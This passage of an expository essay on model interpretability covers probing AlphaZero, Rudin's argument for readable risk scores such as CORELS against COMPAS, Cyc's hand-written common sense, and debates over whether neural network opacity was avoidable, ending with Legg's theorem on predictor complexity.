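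However, the predictions were often incomplete, so what AlphaZero computes is not identical to the human concepts. McGrath and colleagues also stress that probes find correlations. A layer may contain a readable value for king safety that has no effect on the chosen move. Probing for a list of human concepts also cannot reveal an idea that no human has had.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

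Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched for ideas of the second kind. They began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo apart, preferred different moves, since whatever separates the two is probably advanced. In each position, AlphaZero's search had chosen one line of play and rejected others. The researchers looked for a direction in the network's activity, a list of numbers v with as few non-zero entries as possible, that satisfied

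`v · z(chosen) ≥ v · z(rejected)`

at every step of the lines, where z is the activity at that step. Such a direction is a candidate for the idea behind the choice. (If the chosen line avoids something, the inequality runs the other way.)

Two filters removed more than 98% of the candidate ideas. The first tested whether an idea could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the idea's positions. This student trained on some of the idea's positions and then had to choose moves in others. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games instead helped much less. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The second used 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and kept an idea only if patterns in the network's activity on AlphaZero's positions described it better than those on the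 human positions. It removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

Four leading grandmasters, including former world champions, then tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining ideas. After studying AlphaZero's moves in such positions, all four chose its moves more often in new positions than they had at first. In one position, most players would capture a pawn or piece on the kingside with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board.

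Four people is a very small sample. The study compared each player with their own earlier results, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the kind of moves AlphaZero plays. The scores also measured agreement with AlphaZero, and higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean a grandmaster will win more games. The method finds only ideas that correspond to a straight direction in the network's activity.

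The researchers also deliberately avoided putting the ideas into words and relied on the grandmasters to generalise from examples. Knowledge did pass from the weights to people, but not in a form that anyone could add to an evaluation function as another term.

### The bitter lesson

In the 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton used chess and other cases to argue that search and learning, two general methods that exploit growing computing power, have far outperformed methods built on human knowledge over seventy years of AI research. Researchers keep building in what they know about a subject, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress later stalls and a breakthrough comes from scaling up computation instead. His examples include Deep Blue, which defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 mainly through massive search, as well as Go, speech recognition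 and computer vision. His argument would count most heavily against projects such as Cyc, which set out to write down common sense by hand.

Stockfish's hand-written evaluation fits this pattern closely. Experts had refined it for years, but a neural network outperformed it by 90 Elo when it was introduced. Three years later, removing the hand-written evaluation barely affected the engine's playing strength.

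In *A Better Lesson*, also from 2019, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that learning systems still depend on human ingenuity, which has moved into the design of the network. Image networks, for instance, work well partly because people designed them to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in a picture. Stockfish supports Brooks's point. A person decided to describe every piece in relation to the king, and people wrote the search rules. Stockfish 18 added inputs showing which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns. The old evaluation had terms for both threats and pawn structure. People now choose the network's inputs, and training sets how much each one counts. Built this way, Stockfish has repeatedly beaten Leela, whose larger network learned from self-play, although Stockfish now trains on positions that a Leela network has scored.

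Sutton could answer that his claim is about the long run, and that bigger networks on faster machines will eventually make such inputs unnecessary. Six years of Stockfish development is too short a period to test that. But chess is an unusually favourable case for learning. The rules define a win exactly, and a computer can generate as many games as it needs, so developers could give up a readable evaluation and still measure any change in the program's strength to within 2 Elo. A hospital or a court has perhaps a few thousand past cases, often learns the outcome years later, and can't replay any of them.

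## Risk scores: where a short readable rule predicts as well

Courts in the United States use risk scores to help decide who gets bail or parole. One widely used score, COMPAS, estimates the risk that a person will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 factors, and the company that sells it keeps the formula secret. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that such decisions should rely on models that people can read in full. A computer can learn a rule from past cases and store it as a few lines of text instead of weights, so people don't have to go back to writing the rules by hand.

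### The argument against explaining opaque models

A common alternative is to keep the opaque model and build a second, simpler model to explain it. Rudin objects that the second model can't be completely faithful, because if it were, it could replace the first. An explanation that matches the original model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and users don't know which cases those are.

Matching outputs isn't enough either, since two models can reach the same answers from different inputs. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores. The linear model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and Rudin thinks it may not depend on race at all, except through the correlation of race with age and criminal history. (Her objection applies to models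 that imitate outputs. Mechanistic interpretability starts from the weights, which would avoid this particular mistake.)

Her second premise is that opaque models hide errors. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), and a defendant who can't see the formula can't tell whether a mistake affected the score. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects many judges don't know this. In medicine, researchers found that their X-ray network was picking up on the word "portable" in the images, which described the equipment rather than the patient.

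Rudin calls it a myth that opaque models predict better and that people must therefore put up with these problems, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and prior arrests. When she worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, the algorithms' performance on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. The readable models helped more because power engineers could comment on them and point out problems in the data.

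### Three rules against 130 factors

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present an algorithm called CORELS that learns short lists of rules. From ProPublica's records for Broward County, Florida, it produced this list for predicting an arrest within two years:

`if age is 18–20 and sex is male: predict arrest`

`else if age is 21–23 and prior offences are 2–3: predict arrest`

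`else if prior offences are more than 3: predict arrest`

`else: predict no arrest`

Maria, an invented defendant, is 22 and has two prior offences. The first rule doesn't apply to her but the second does, so the list predicts arrest. If she were 24 with the same record, it would predict no arrest. Her lawyer can see that her age determined the prediction and can argue about whether it should. The lawyer might also point out that the list predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a 19-year-old woman with three prior offences.

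The researchers trained CORELS on nine tenths of the data and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times. The resulting lists, which differed slightly in their age bands, were right 66.5% of the time on average. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, counting scores of 5 or more out of 10 as predictions of arrest. This difference of 0.5 points is much smaller than the variation between test sets, which was about 2 points.

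CORELS probably had an advantage, because it learned from people in the same county. Other algorithms trained on the same data are a fairer comparison, and none of them, including random forests (which combine many decision trees), was significantly more accurate than CORELS. But all of these methods are wrong for one person in three, so their similar accuracy may be due as much to the limits of the data as to the quality of short rules.

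A readable list can still be unfair. Like COMPAS, this one wrongly predicts arrest more often for black defendants than for white ones. The list contains no rule about race, and CORELS chose none even when race was available. Angelino and colleagues point instead to age and criminal history. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 earlier crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. Because the list is readable, people can see that it uses these facts and debate whether a court should use them.

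Experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, while a computer learned the readable rule that predicts as well. Rudin says COMPAS's documentation suggests that it would be readable if the company published it. COMPAS is opaque because it is secret, whereas a large neural network is opaque even to someone who has all the weights.

An algorithm can also learn a points system, like those doctors use. An earlier version of the paper, *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions* (2018), includes one for the risk of arrest within three years of release:

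| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| At least 2 prior arrests | 1 |
| At least 5 prior arrests | 1 |
| Prior arrests for breaking a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

If Maria's two offences both led to arrests, and neither was for breaking a local ordinance, she has 2 points. The score sheet converts 2 points to a risk of 73.1%, 1 point to 50%, and 0 points to 26.9%.

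### Finding the best short list

Finding the best simple model can be very hard. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

`share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules`

With λ set to 0.005, an extra rule is worth including only if it lowers the error rate by at least half a percentage point. In the main experiment, CORELS had 122 possible conditions, which allow about 1.8 million ordered lists of three conditions and 25 billion of five.

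The algorithm saves time by ruling out many lists at once. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 34% of people, for a total of 0.34 + 0.015 = 0.355. Another list begins with two rules that already misclassify 35% of people. Later rules can't change those answers, so every list with this beginning will score at least 0.35 + 0.01 = 0.36, and CORELS can discard them all. Once it has checked or discarded every list, it has proved that the best one it found is optimal. The proof covers only the training data, the given conditions and lists of this form, so a different kind of model could still do better.

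On the Broward County data this took less than a minute. Rudin admits that readable models often require more computing and more expert time, but considers a flawed bail decision much worse. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to keep models small took significantly longer to train. They call this an "interpretability tax".

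### The FICO credit challenge

In 2018 FICO, the company behind a well-known American credit score, held a competition in explainable machine learning. It supplied about 10,000 applications for home equity credit lines, each with 23 features. Entrants had to predict whether the borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. According to Rudin, the organisers asked for a black box and an explanation of it because they didn't expect a readable model to be accurate enough. Her team at Duke University submitted a readable model instead.

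*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes the model, which first turns each feature into yes-or-no conditions, such as "average months on file is 48 or less", and gives each condition a number of points. It divides the features into ten groups, such as late payments and length of credit history. It adds up the points in each group, converts each total into a risk, and takes a weighted sum of the ten risks as the final prediction. Mathematically this is a small two-layer network, but each unit in the first layer has a name and uses only one to four related features. The designers also required that the predicted risk never rise as, for example, a credit history gets longer.

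The model had an AUC of about 0.80, where AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Neural networks with up to eight layers did no better. The team won a special award from FICO, but FICO drew a different lesson from the competition, that "complex machine learning algorithms can also be explainable".

The experiment also supports the objection to Rudin's argument that readable models do well only when somebody has already prepared meaningful inputs. All the methods, including the neural networks, performed better with the yes-or-no conditions than with the original numbers. Much of the useful work therefore came before training the final model. Rudin accepts this condition, but considers preparing the inputs a normal part of the job and thinks readable models make it easier.

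### Why an accurate simple model might exist

The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. In 2001 he named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set consists of all models whose error is within a chosen margin of the best model's. If the best model is wrong 33% of the time and the margin is one percentage point, the set includes every model that is wrong at most 34% of the time.

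*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) gives two conditions under which the Rashomon set must contain a simple model. The first is that every complicated model has a simple one nearby, meaning one that computes nearly the same function. The second is that the Rashomon set is large enough to include a complicated model and everything near it, which would include the simple model. The first condition may not hold for a given kind of data.

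Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that noisy outcomes enlarge the set of models that are about equally accurate. For example, if a defendant has a 50% chance of being arrested, "arrest" and "no arrest" are equally likely to be wrong. Models can differ on many such people and still be equally accurate, so a simple model can make crude predictions for them without losing accuracy. But a photograph of a chair has only one correct label, so a model that changes its answer from "chair" makes an error.

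Rudin also retells an example from credit scoring. Bruce Hoadley, who designed scores at FICO, found that models with 27 to 36 inputs performed equally well. His large readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman dismissed this as an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm for noisy data.

She doesn't claim the same for images and language, where she agrees that enormously complex networks dominate. In 2018 she hoped to make some image networks partly readable. A network for identifying birds, for instance, compared parts of a photograph with parts of its training images, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow, and was about as accurate as the network it was based on. A user can see which parts it matched but not why, because the measure of similarity was learned and is encoded in the weights.

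### How readable models compare now

Rudin suggested banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. How often that ban would apply depends on how well black boxes predict, and they have become much better since 2018.

The best models for tables are now mostly large networks trained in advance on many tables. *TabAbax* (2026) reports an October 2026 leaderboard that uses Elo ratings, as in chess, with datasets in place of games. On 98 classification datasets, the leading model, Kumo-Tabular, was rated 1,405, and the best linear model was rated 948. This gap means Kumo-Tabular should do better than the linear model on about 93% of datasets.

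Elo ratings measure how often a model wins but not by how much, which matters because a tiny improvement in accuracy may not justify using an opaque model. An earlier benchmark, *TabArena* (2025), also measured the size of the gap. Switching from the best linear model to the best method for each dataset would have reduced error by 31% on average, compared with 6% when switching from the top-rated method, a neural network. Plain linear models are therefore clearly less accurate on many tables.

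Rudin considers plain linear models too simple anyway. The risk of rearrest should fall with age and then level off, which a straight line can't represent. She recommends small optimised decision trees and additive models, which have the form

`score = f1(age) + f2(prior offences) + …`

Each f is a curve that a person can plot and inspect. The *TabAbax* leaderboard includes no additive models, so it doesn't test this claim directly. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) reports that one type of additive model, the explainable boosting machine, is competitive with XGBoost, a popular method that adds up many decision trees, on several standard datasets. But XGBoost is now almost 300 points behind Kumo-Tabular in classification, so matching it, which was good evidence against a trade-off in 2018, is much weaker evidence today.

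Billa and colleagues compared readable methods only with one another. Explainable boosting machines and searches for short formulas did best at predicting numbers, but no method was consistently best at predicting categories. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a readable neural network that beat standard readable models on nearly all the datasets tested and came close to black-box models. This suggests that standard readable models lose some accuracy that better designs can partly recover.

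The new pretrained networks are hard to interpret. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), a first attempt to study how one family of them works internally, found some interpretable structure but reports that very little is known about how they reach their predictions.

### How hard it is to answer questions about a model

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares models by how much computation it takes to answer questions about their decisions. For example, an applicant refused a loan might ask how few yes-or-no inputs would have to change for the bank to approve it.

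To find the fewest changes that would turn a rejection into an approval, a computer can rank a linear model's inputs by how much changing each would raise the score, and change the most effective ones first. For a decision tree, it can go through the endings that mean "approve" and count how many answers would have to change to reach each one. In a neural network, changing one input can switch neurons on or off and so alter the effect of the others. The problem is then NP-complete, like verifying the ACAS Xu networks.

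The researchers proved results for four questions. "Fast" means the running time grows only polynomially with model size. The first column covers a class of diagrams that includes decision trees.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses the decision? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Do these inputs alone guarantee the decision? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
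| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees it? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete (probably harder still) |
| With some inputs fixed, how many cases get a "yes"? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Every label other than "fast" marks a problem with no known efficient general method. No question is easier to answer for networks than for the other two kinds of model, but the counting question is just as hard for linear models. A finer analysis showed that some questions are harder for deep networks than for shallow ones. Later work, including *Additive Models Explained* (2025), extends the approach to additive models.

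Knowing the smallest change that would reverse a decision doesn't always help the person affected. Rudin points out that the smallest change to a loan application may not be the easiest one for the applicant, who might find it simpler to save money than to get a better-paid job. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their measure captures what people mean by interpretability. A computer can quickly find the smallest change to the input that would reverse a decision tree's answer, even when the tree is too large for anyone to read.

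## World knowledge: Cyc, language models and the source of opacity

The four short rules that CORELS learned for predicting rearrest couldn't hold what an adult knows about horses, barns and parents. In 1984 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat set out to write down such everyday knowledge in a project called Cyc, which he worked on until his death in 2023. Cyc is probably the most determined attempt to state in readable form what language models now store in weights.

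### Writing common sense by hand

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how Cyc's staff found knowledge to write down. They read random pieces of text and looked for places where the writer relied on knowledge that every reader has. For example, in "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet," readers know that "its" refers to the horse. If "roof" replaces "head", they know that it refers to the barn. They can tell because they know that horses have heads, barns have roofs, and barns don't have heads. Encyclopedias rarely include such facts.

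The staff then made each fact as general as they could. "Different horses don't share a leg" became "different physical objects don't share physical parts". They couldn't go much further, because different objects can share an owner or a price. Generalising saved a lot of work. There are around 100 million pairings among the 10,000 most common kinds of living things, and the staff would have needed separate rules to record that no moose is a mouse, and so on. Instead, they connected Cyc to the standard biological classification and added one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other.

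Each rule went into Cyc as a statement in formal logic. "People love their children" looks like this:

`(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))`

In words, for every x and y, if x is a person and x is a parent of y, then x loves y. A program called an inference engine combines such rules to answer questions. Suppose a person sees their daughter take her first step, and somebody asks whether the person is smiling. Six rules are enough:

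1. People love their children.
2. A daughter is a child of her parents.
3. Anyone who sees an event knows who did what.
4. A first step is a major achievement.
5. People are happy to learn of a major achievement by somebody they love.
6. Happy people smile.

The engine starts by assuming that the parent is not smiling. Rules 1 and 2 imply that the parent loves the daughter. By rule 3, the parent knows that she has just walked for the first time, which is a major achievement under rule 4. The parent is therefore happy and, by rule 6, smiling. This contradicts the starting assumption, so the engine rejects that assumption and answers yes. Anyone who asks why can see the same steps in somewhat stilted English, along with the source of every rule.

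Cyc's logic is sound, but its rules are only usually true. If five rules each held independently in 95% of cases, all five would hold in only 77%. Cyc often produces arguments with a hundred steps, and a hundred independent rules that were each 99% reliable would all hold only 37% of the time. A readable argument can therefore still be wrong, but a reader can see which step to doubt.

Speed was a harder problem. Cyc's general method of proof was so slow that more than a million queries in a row timed out when they reached it, and around 2013 the team quietly switched it off. Cyc now relies on over 1,100 specialised reasoners, up from 20 in 1989. One of them stores chains of locations in advance, so it can check in one step whether Austin is in the Milky Way. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the staff showed its reasoning to human experts, asked how they avoided so many steps, and programmed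 the shortcut. This worked because the experts could follow Cyc's reasoning, which they couldn't do with a network's weights.

### Size, cost and outcome

By 2023 a team of logicians and programmers had spent 2,000 person-years on Cyc's knowledge base. *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025) puts its size at about 30 million assertions and its cost at $200 million, or roughly $7 per assertion. If the average assertion is 60 characters long, the knowledge base would fill 1.8 gigabytes, a tenth of the size of the 7B language model's weights. A person reading one assertion every ten seconds for 2,000 hours a year would need about 42 years to finish, so Cyc, like an operating system, can be read only one part at a time.

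Lenat intended people to write only part of Cyc's knowledge. Once Cyc contained enough common sense, he expected it to understand ordinary text and acquire the rest by reading. The 1985 plan allowed about 150 person-years of writing before the first applications. Lenat later predicted that Cyc would start learning on its own around 1995, but according to Liu, that breakthrough never came.

Cyc found commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. Doctors could type questions in ordinary English, and the system was supposed to explain each choice of patient. But conventional databases also do well at this kind of specialist work, and it is hard to tell how much Cyc's common-sense knowledge contributed.

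Cyc's secrecy makes its failure harder to interpret. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) calls Cyc's reception outside the company lukewarm and suggests its closed system as a possible reason. Cyc never competed on public benchmarks, so nobody knows how far behind it was. A larger team probably wouldn't have helped, since Lenat and Marcus report that experiments with larger teams generally lowered total output. Cyc is good evidence that one well-funded group couldn't write down enough common sense in four decades, but weaker evidence that nobody could.

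### How a language model acquires the same facts

Language models learn by reading from the start, without the handwritten foundation that Lenat thought they would need. Suppose the sentence about the barn's wet roof appears in a training document and continues "so nobody went up the ladder". If the model gives "ladder" a probability of 1% after "the", the word takes 6.6 bits to encode. Gradient descent changes the weights slightly to raise that probability. At 10%, the word would take only 3.3 bits. A model can predict "ladder" better if its weights reflect that barns have roofs and that people climb ladders to reach them, so training on many such sentences pushes the weights toward reflecting these facts.

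No one on staff decides to include barns, and no one knows in advance which weights will store the fact. It may be spread over many weights, and the model may store "animals have heads" once as a general rule or many times for different animals. Josh Batson, an interpretability researcher at the AI company Anthropic, told Lawfare that such models are "almost being grown" rather than engineered. He compared them to a trained horse that stops for reasons its rider can't see.

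The disadvantage is clearest when an answer is wrong. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus reported that ChatGPT wrote that Romeo commits suicide at the end of the play, then wrote that there was no way to know whether he dies during it. Models have improved a lot since then, but a wrong answer still doesn't come with a list of the rules that produced it. In Cyc, somebody can find the faulty rule and rewrite it. Lenat and Marcus wanted to combine the two systems. People would then be suspicious of a language model's claim if no logical argument supported it, and of a logical conclusion if hardly any human text gave an example of it.

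### "Giant inscrutable matrices"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the best-known critic of what he calls "giant inscrutable matrices", the grids of numbers that make up a network's weights. He thinks building AI out of them was a dangerous choice, because nobody can check what such a system is trying to do. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, he says it would be possible to overcome all the difficulties he describes with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he doubts that people will get either.

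In the pseudonymous post *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, 1a3orn (2023) replies that the matrices are mostly not the source of the opacity. The main argument is that no other kind of model would be simpler if it matched the perplexity of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on all human text. (Perplexity measures a model's average uncertainty when it predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain as if it had to choose among eight equally likely tokens.) People can write about anything that exists, might exist or couldn't exist, so a model that predicts their writing well must represent a great deal of the world, whatever it is built from.

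Part of this is certainly right. A million independent yes-or-no facts can't fit into fewer than a million bits, in any form. If text depends on a huge number of such facts, every good predictor of text has to store a huge amount. But this is only a minimum, and trained networks may be well above it. In the experiments by Abudy and colleagues, the usual training objectives at least tripled the length of an exact network, and the extra bits can't have come from the language. Superposition, if it occurs as researchers suspect, also results from how networks store features, not from what the features are about. The stronger claim, that every alternative would be about as hard to read, is an untested prediction, because nobody has built a very different kind of model that predicts text as well as GPT-4.

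1a3orn also argues that general intelligence probably requires large numbers of simple connected units. Evolution repeatedly produced clever animals by enlarging brains, and within a few years neural networks beat vision and translation programs that engineers had spent years writing, much as *The Bitter Lesson* would predict. Among systems built from such units, matrices may be the most readable. Software can copy weights exactly and run the layers in a fixed order, whereas biological neurons fire at different times and researchers struggle to measure the strength of even a single connection. This comparison with brains is well supported, but the argument from evolution shows only what has worked so far, and 1a3orn doesn't present it as proof.

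One critic saw a contradiction here. Interpretability researchers assume that people can translate a network into a readable program, but if such a program exists, engineers could in principle have written it directly, as they once did for chess evaluation. 1a3orn answered that a program can exist without anyone being able to find it. For example, every ReLU network is equivalent to some decision tree, but searching for that tree might take impractically long. Both sides can cite earlier cases, since people wrote a strong chess evaluation by hand but didn't manage to write down common sense.

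The post ends with an astronomer in 1600 who dismisses Tycho Brahe's vast tables of planetary positions as inscrutable. Johannes Kepler then used those tables to discover his laws. The analogy is encouraging, but Kepler succeeded because the planets follow a few short laws. Much of what people know about balloons or barns may not follow from any such laws.

### A causal model without its labels

Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues that the many people who assume models built from logic or probability are readable and neural networks are not are mistaking the labels for the model. His example is a well-known causal diagram associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In it, the season affects how often it rains and how often a sprinkler runs. Rain or the sprinkler can make the pavement wet, which makes it slippery.

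With some invented numbers, the diagram can answer questions. Suppose that on a spring day the probability of rain is 0.4, the probability that the sprinkler runs is 0.1, and the two are independent. The pavement is wet if at least one of them happens:

`P(wet) = 1 − (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.46`

`P(rain given wet) = 0.4 / 0.46 = 0.87`

A wet pavement in spring therefore almost always means rain. In summer, with probabilities of 0.1 for rain and 0.5 for the sprinkler, the same calculation puts the probability that it rained at 0.1 / 0.55, or about 0.18. Both results match common sense, and the model seems clear.

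Now replace the names with arbitrary codes:

`P(k4) = 1 − (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.46`

`P(k3 given k4) = 0.4 / 0.46 = 0.87`

The answers are the same because the calculation never used the names. It could also describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. A researcher would have to compare k3's value with events in the world to find out what it stands for. Researchers must do the same to find out whether a neuron responds to trees. A variable labelled "tree" is no easier to check, and its label may give false confidence. Wentworth suggests that people are lucky that neural networks are winning, because the lack of labels makes it obvious that people don't know what the parts of a network represent.

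An example is AM, a program Lenat wrote in the 1970s that generated mathematical concepts by modifying existing ones. When it arrived at a concept he recognised, such as the prime numbers, it was Lenat who gave the concept its usual name. Readers could tell from that name what AM had found.

Wentworth extended the argument to large programs written by people. A variable often stops matching its name after enough edits, and many ordinary bugs are of this kind. If somebody changed 100 to 128 in the leap-year test called `not_a_century`, the test would keep its name but no longer identify century years. In a program with a million lines, readers have to trust most of the names. He conceded that the problem is worse when a computer generates a system of the same size.

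The argument is correct about the arithmetic, but it gives too little weight to how labels get into hand-built models. If an engineer connects a rain gauge to the variable "rain", the label records a design decision that anyone can check by looking at the gauge. The leap-year neuron was readable for the same reason. One reader of Wentworth's post concluded that the important word in "deep learning" is "learning". A causal diagram with a billion variables inferred from data would be unreadable, even though a neural network would be readable if people had designed its neurons one by one.

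### Five parts or five thousand

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agreed with most of this but thought the title went too far. Suppose one method solves a problem with 5 unlabelled parts and another needs 5,000. The first is easier to understand, because five unknown variables can be matched to five known quantities in only 120 ways, and somebody could test them all in an afternoon. But if one system has a trillion parts and the other a quadrillion, neither is readable, and calling one of them "more interpretable" is misleading. Byrnes expected that a probabilistic model with human-level knowledge would have at least millions of parts. His more modest version of Wentworth's claim is that systems based on logic or probability can be giant inscrutable messes too.

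Other readers argued that structure helps at any size. If researchers discovered that a neural network was performing probabilistic inference over a huge causal diagram, they would celebrate, even if they couldn't read the diagram. Someone who builds such a system directly knows this from the start. In a neural network, almost any calculation could be happening in any layer, so inspectors have more to search. This seems right, and it means that Wentworth's "no less interpretable" is too strong even for large systems, although inspectors still can't work out what k3 means just from knowing the method of inference.

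A researcher in probabilistic programming, which expresses statistical models as code, offered large, readable systems as counterexamples, including the Unity game engine, Pixar's rendering software and the epidemic simulator GLEAMviz. No one person understands the whole of any of these programs, yet teams can build, use and repair them, so size alone doesn't make a model opaque. But these programs model light, motion and infection, and relatively short equations can describe much of their behaviour. Pixar's software can calculate how light reflects from a tyre, but an artist has to specify that the tyre is black.

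### Was opacity avoidable?

In August 2025 Byrnes used the same fact about tyres to ask whether opacity was ever avoidable. If programmers write "tyres are usually black" into an AI's source code, they also have to write the exceptions, such as muddy tyres, and then do the same for the rest of the world, until the code is too long and complicated for anyone to understand. If they don't, the code must contain a learning algorithm that can find out about tyres. That algorithm may be short and clear, but what it learns can still be opaque. The algorithm that produced OpenAI's GPT-3 was also short and clear, and Yudkowsky counts the model's 175 billion weights among the inscrutable matrices. Replacing those weights with billions of unlabelled arrows in a causal diagram wouldn't make the model easier to understand.

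Cyc suggests that the first option fails for a slightly different reason. It was hard to write enough assertions and to reason with them quickly, although each assertion remained readable on its own even when there were 30 million of them.

Several people replied that the second option leaves more room than Byrnes allowed. One reply drew on computer security, where engineers usually make software secure by restricting how they build it, rather than by trying to secure an arbitrary program afterwards. Proving that a program is safe can be fairly easy if it is written in a language designed for proofs, but close to impossible if it is an unknown file from the internet. CORELS, which can return only short lists of rules, is a successful small-scale example of a restricted method. Sparse training applies a similar restriction to language models by forcing most of a network's weights to zero.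 Nobody has yet shown that a restricted method can match the strongest models.

In another reply, an AI might still need a billion concepts, but its learning algorithm would store them all in a known format, each with a known role in reasoning. People would then understand how the system used its concepts without having to read every one. The idea is coherent, but standard gradient descent doesn't work this way, and the proposal doesn't include a method for building an algorithm that would. Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, examines the related hope of a "beautiful algorithm for intelligence" that would be safe because its code was clear, and labels the discussion "intuitive speculation", which would also fit much of this debate.

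A third group thought that only an AI's goals need to be readable. An AI more capable than people will understand things they don't, so its picture of the world can't be fully readable to them. If it kept its goals in a separate, simple part, people could check just that part. Current language models have no obvious part of this kind, because the same weights store facts and influence decisions. Reading a separate goal would help, but people would also have to understand the concepts and beliefs it depends on. The goal would have to refer to things like humans or kindness, and the AI's concept of kindness might differ from ours in ways that matter. Beliefs can also change how an AI pursues a harmless-looking goal. An AI that wanted paperclips might behave very strangely if it believed it was in a simulation whose operators would reward it with real paperclips.

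### Legg's theorem

One participant in the 2025 discussion thought that mathematics had already settled the matter. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that sufficiently powerful predictors must be complex. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff had proposed a method in 1964 that is short to state and learns to predict any sequence a computer can generate, but no computer can run it. Legg asked whether a method that computers can run could be similarly simple and general. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, traces the conflict between generality and computability back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam.

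His theorem depends on these definitions:

- A sequence is an infinite string of 0s and 1s that some program can generate. Its complexity is the length in bits of the shortest such program.
- A predictor is a program that takes any finite string and always returns a guess for the next bit. It can use unlimited time and memory.
- A predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are correct. Nobody needs to know when that point comes.

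If a predictor p learns every sequence of complexity n or less, then

`K(p) > n − c`

K(p) is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions as p, and c is a constant that depends on the programming language but not on n or p. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to a million bits must therefore be about a million bits long itself.

The proof constructs a sequence that a given predictor always gets wrong, by making each bit the opposite of the predictor's guess. For example, a predictor might guess 0 first and then repeat the last bit it saw. The first bit is 1, so the predictor guesses 1 and the second bit is 0. It then guesses 0, and the third bit is 1. The result is 101010…. This works for any predictor. A program for the sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a short instruction to reverse each guess, so the sequence is at most slightly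 more complex than the predictor. If a predictor p learns every sequence up to complexity n, the sequence that defeats it must be more complex than n, so p's own complexity can't be much less than n. Legg also showed that little more than n bits is always enough for such a predictor.

The theorem concerns predictors that learn every sequence up to a given complexity, so it doesn't support the participant's conclusion that an AI can predict complex sequences only by being equally complex. A single complex sequence may be easy to learn. For example, a million random bits followed by endless zeros has a complexity of about a million, but a predictor that always guesses 0 learns it.

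The theorem also concerns the predictor's complexity before it has seen any data. For a language model, the natural counterpart of this predictor is the training program, which takes the text as its input. That program can be very short, and the theorem sets no minimum complexity for the weights it produces. We could instead treat the finished weights as the predictor and the prompt as the data. The bound would then apply to the weights, but only if the model could learn every sequence up to some large complexity, which nobody requires of a language model.

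Legg narrowed the theorem further by showing that one short, fixed predictor learns every sequence whose nth bit, once n is large enough, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. At the 300th bit, that limit is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps, so no real computer could generate the sequences that force a predictor to be complex. But the short predictor is useless in practice, because it tries every program up to a length that grows with the data. Legg concluded that a realistic theory would probably have to limit both the predictor and the source of the data, and also consider how fast the predictor learns. His theorem doesn't cover that case, which is the one that matters for language models.

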